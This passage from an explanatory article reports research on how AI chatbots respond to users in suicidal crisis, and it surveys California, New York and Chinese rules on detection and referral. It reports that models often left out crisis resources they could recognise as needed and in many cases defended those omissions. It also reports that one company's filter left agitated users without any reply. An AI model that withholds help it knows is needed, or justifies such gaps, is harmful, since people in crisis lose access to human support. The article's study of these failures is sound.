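Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations in which the referral was incomplete or missing. The chatbot still named a crisis line or emergency service in 77% of them, and only 5.5% never offered any route to human help. Models therefore never offered such a route in about 2% of all the crises they had fully recognised. In about 6% of those crises, the final reply offered none, though some of these users had received a referral earlier in the conversation.

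Models did worse at calming the person down, with the median model meeting 46% of the criteria and the best meeting 75%. They also did no better when the user was closer to acting. Nearly all of them avoided harmful content and moralising, so a test for dangerous replies alone would have missed most of the problems.

One company's filter reacted to the wrong signs. It left users without a reply in 34% of conversations that followed an escalating pattern, in which the user was agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

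Lack of ability doesn't explain most of the omissions. Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models their own inadequate replies next to better ones. For 85% of the marks lost, the model did not pick the reply that met the clinicians' criterion as the better message, but could identify it when given the criterion. In many cases, the models defended leaving out the resource.

Someone who mentions a suicide attempt from ten years ago may not want a helpline number in every reply. Experts also disagree about what a good reply looks like. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate ChatGPT's replies, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Longer replies tended to score higher on DistressBench because they have more room to meet the criteria, but a long list of advice may not help someone in crisis.

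The conversations were also written for the test, and most of the longer ones had only three user messages. Still, other tests found similar failures. Glasner and colleagues cite a study of 29 chatbots, none of which met the study's standard for detecting and managing suicidal ideation. Moen (2026) reports in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* that one consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner for only 4 of 14 descriptions of people with suicidal ideation.

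An automatic banner, as in Ash, can guarantee that the user sees a crisis line whenever the classifier detects a risk. The banner can't calm the user or ask a sensible question, so the quality of the chatbot's reply still matters.

### What the law requires

Several American states require some form of detection for companion chatbots. California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, requires companies that operate them to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal ideation to a crisis service, and companies must publish its details on their websites. New York requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation. Neither law requires users to complete a questionnaire before using a chatbot.

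From July 2027, California will also require companies to report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. Companies must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but they don't have to report the sensitivity or PPV of their software. A high number of referrals could mean that a chatbot has many suicidal users, that it detects them well, or that it shows a helpline to anyone who mentions feeling sad. To tell these apart, the state would need clinicians to read a random sample of conversations, including ones the software had not flagged.

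California also lets people sue if a violation has harmed them. This gives companies a reason to set a low threshold for flagging users, because a missed case could lead to a lawsuit and an unnecessary helpline number almost certainly won't. The incentive is reasonable as long as flagged users are only given a referral.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a much stronger duty in its draft rules on humanlike AI. If a user explicitly said they were going to kill or harm themselves, a staff member would have to take over the conversation, and the company would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Limiting the duty to explicit statements should keep the PPV fairly high, but it would not help people who only hint at what they are thinking, and users could learn which words to avoid.
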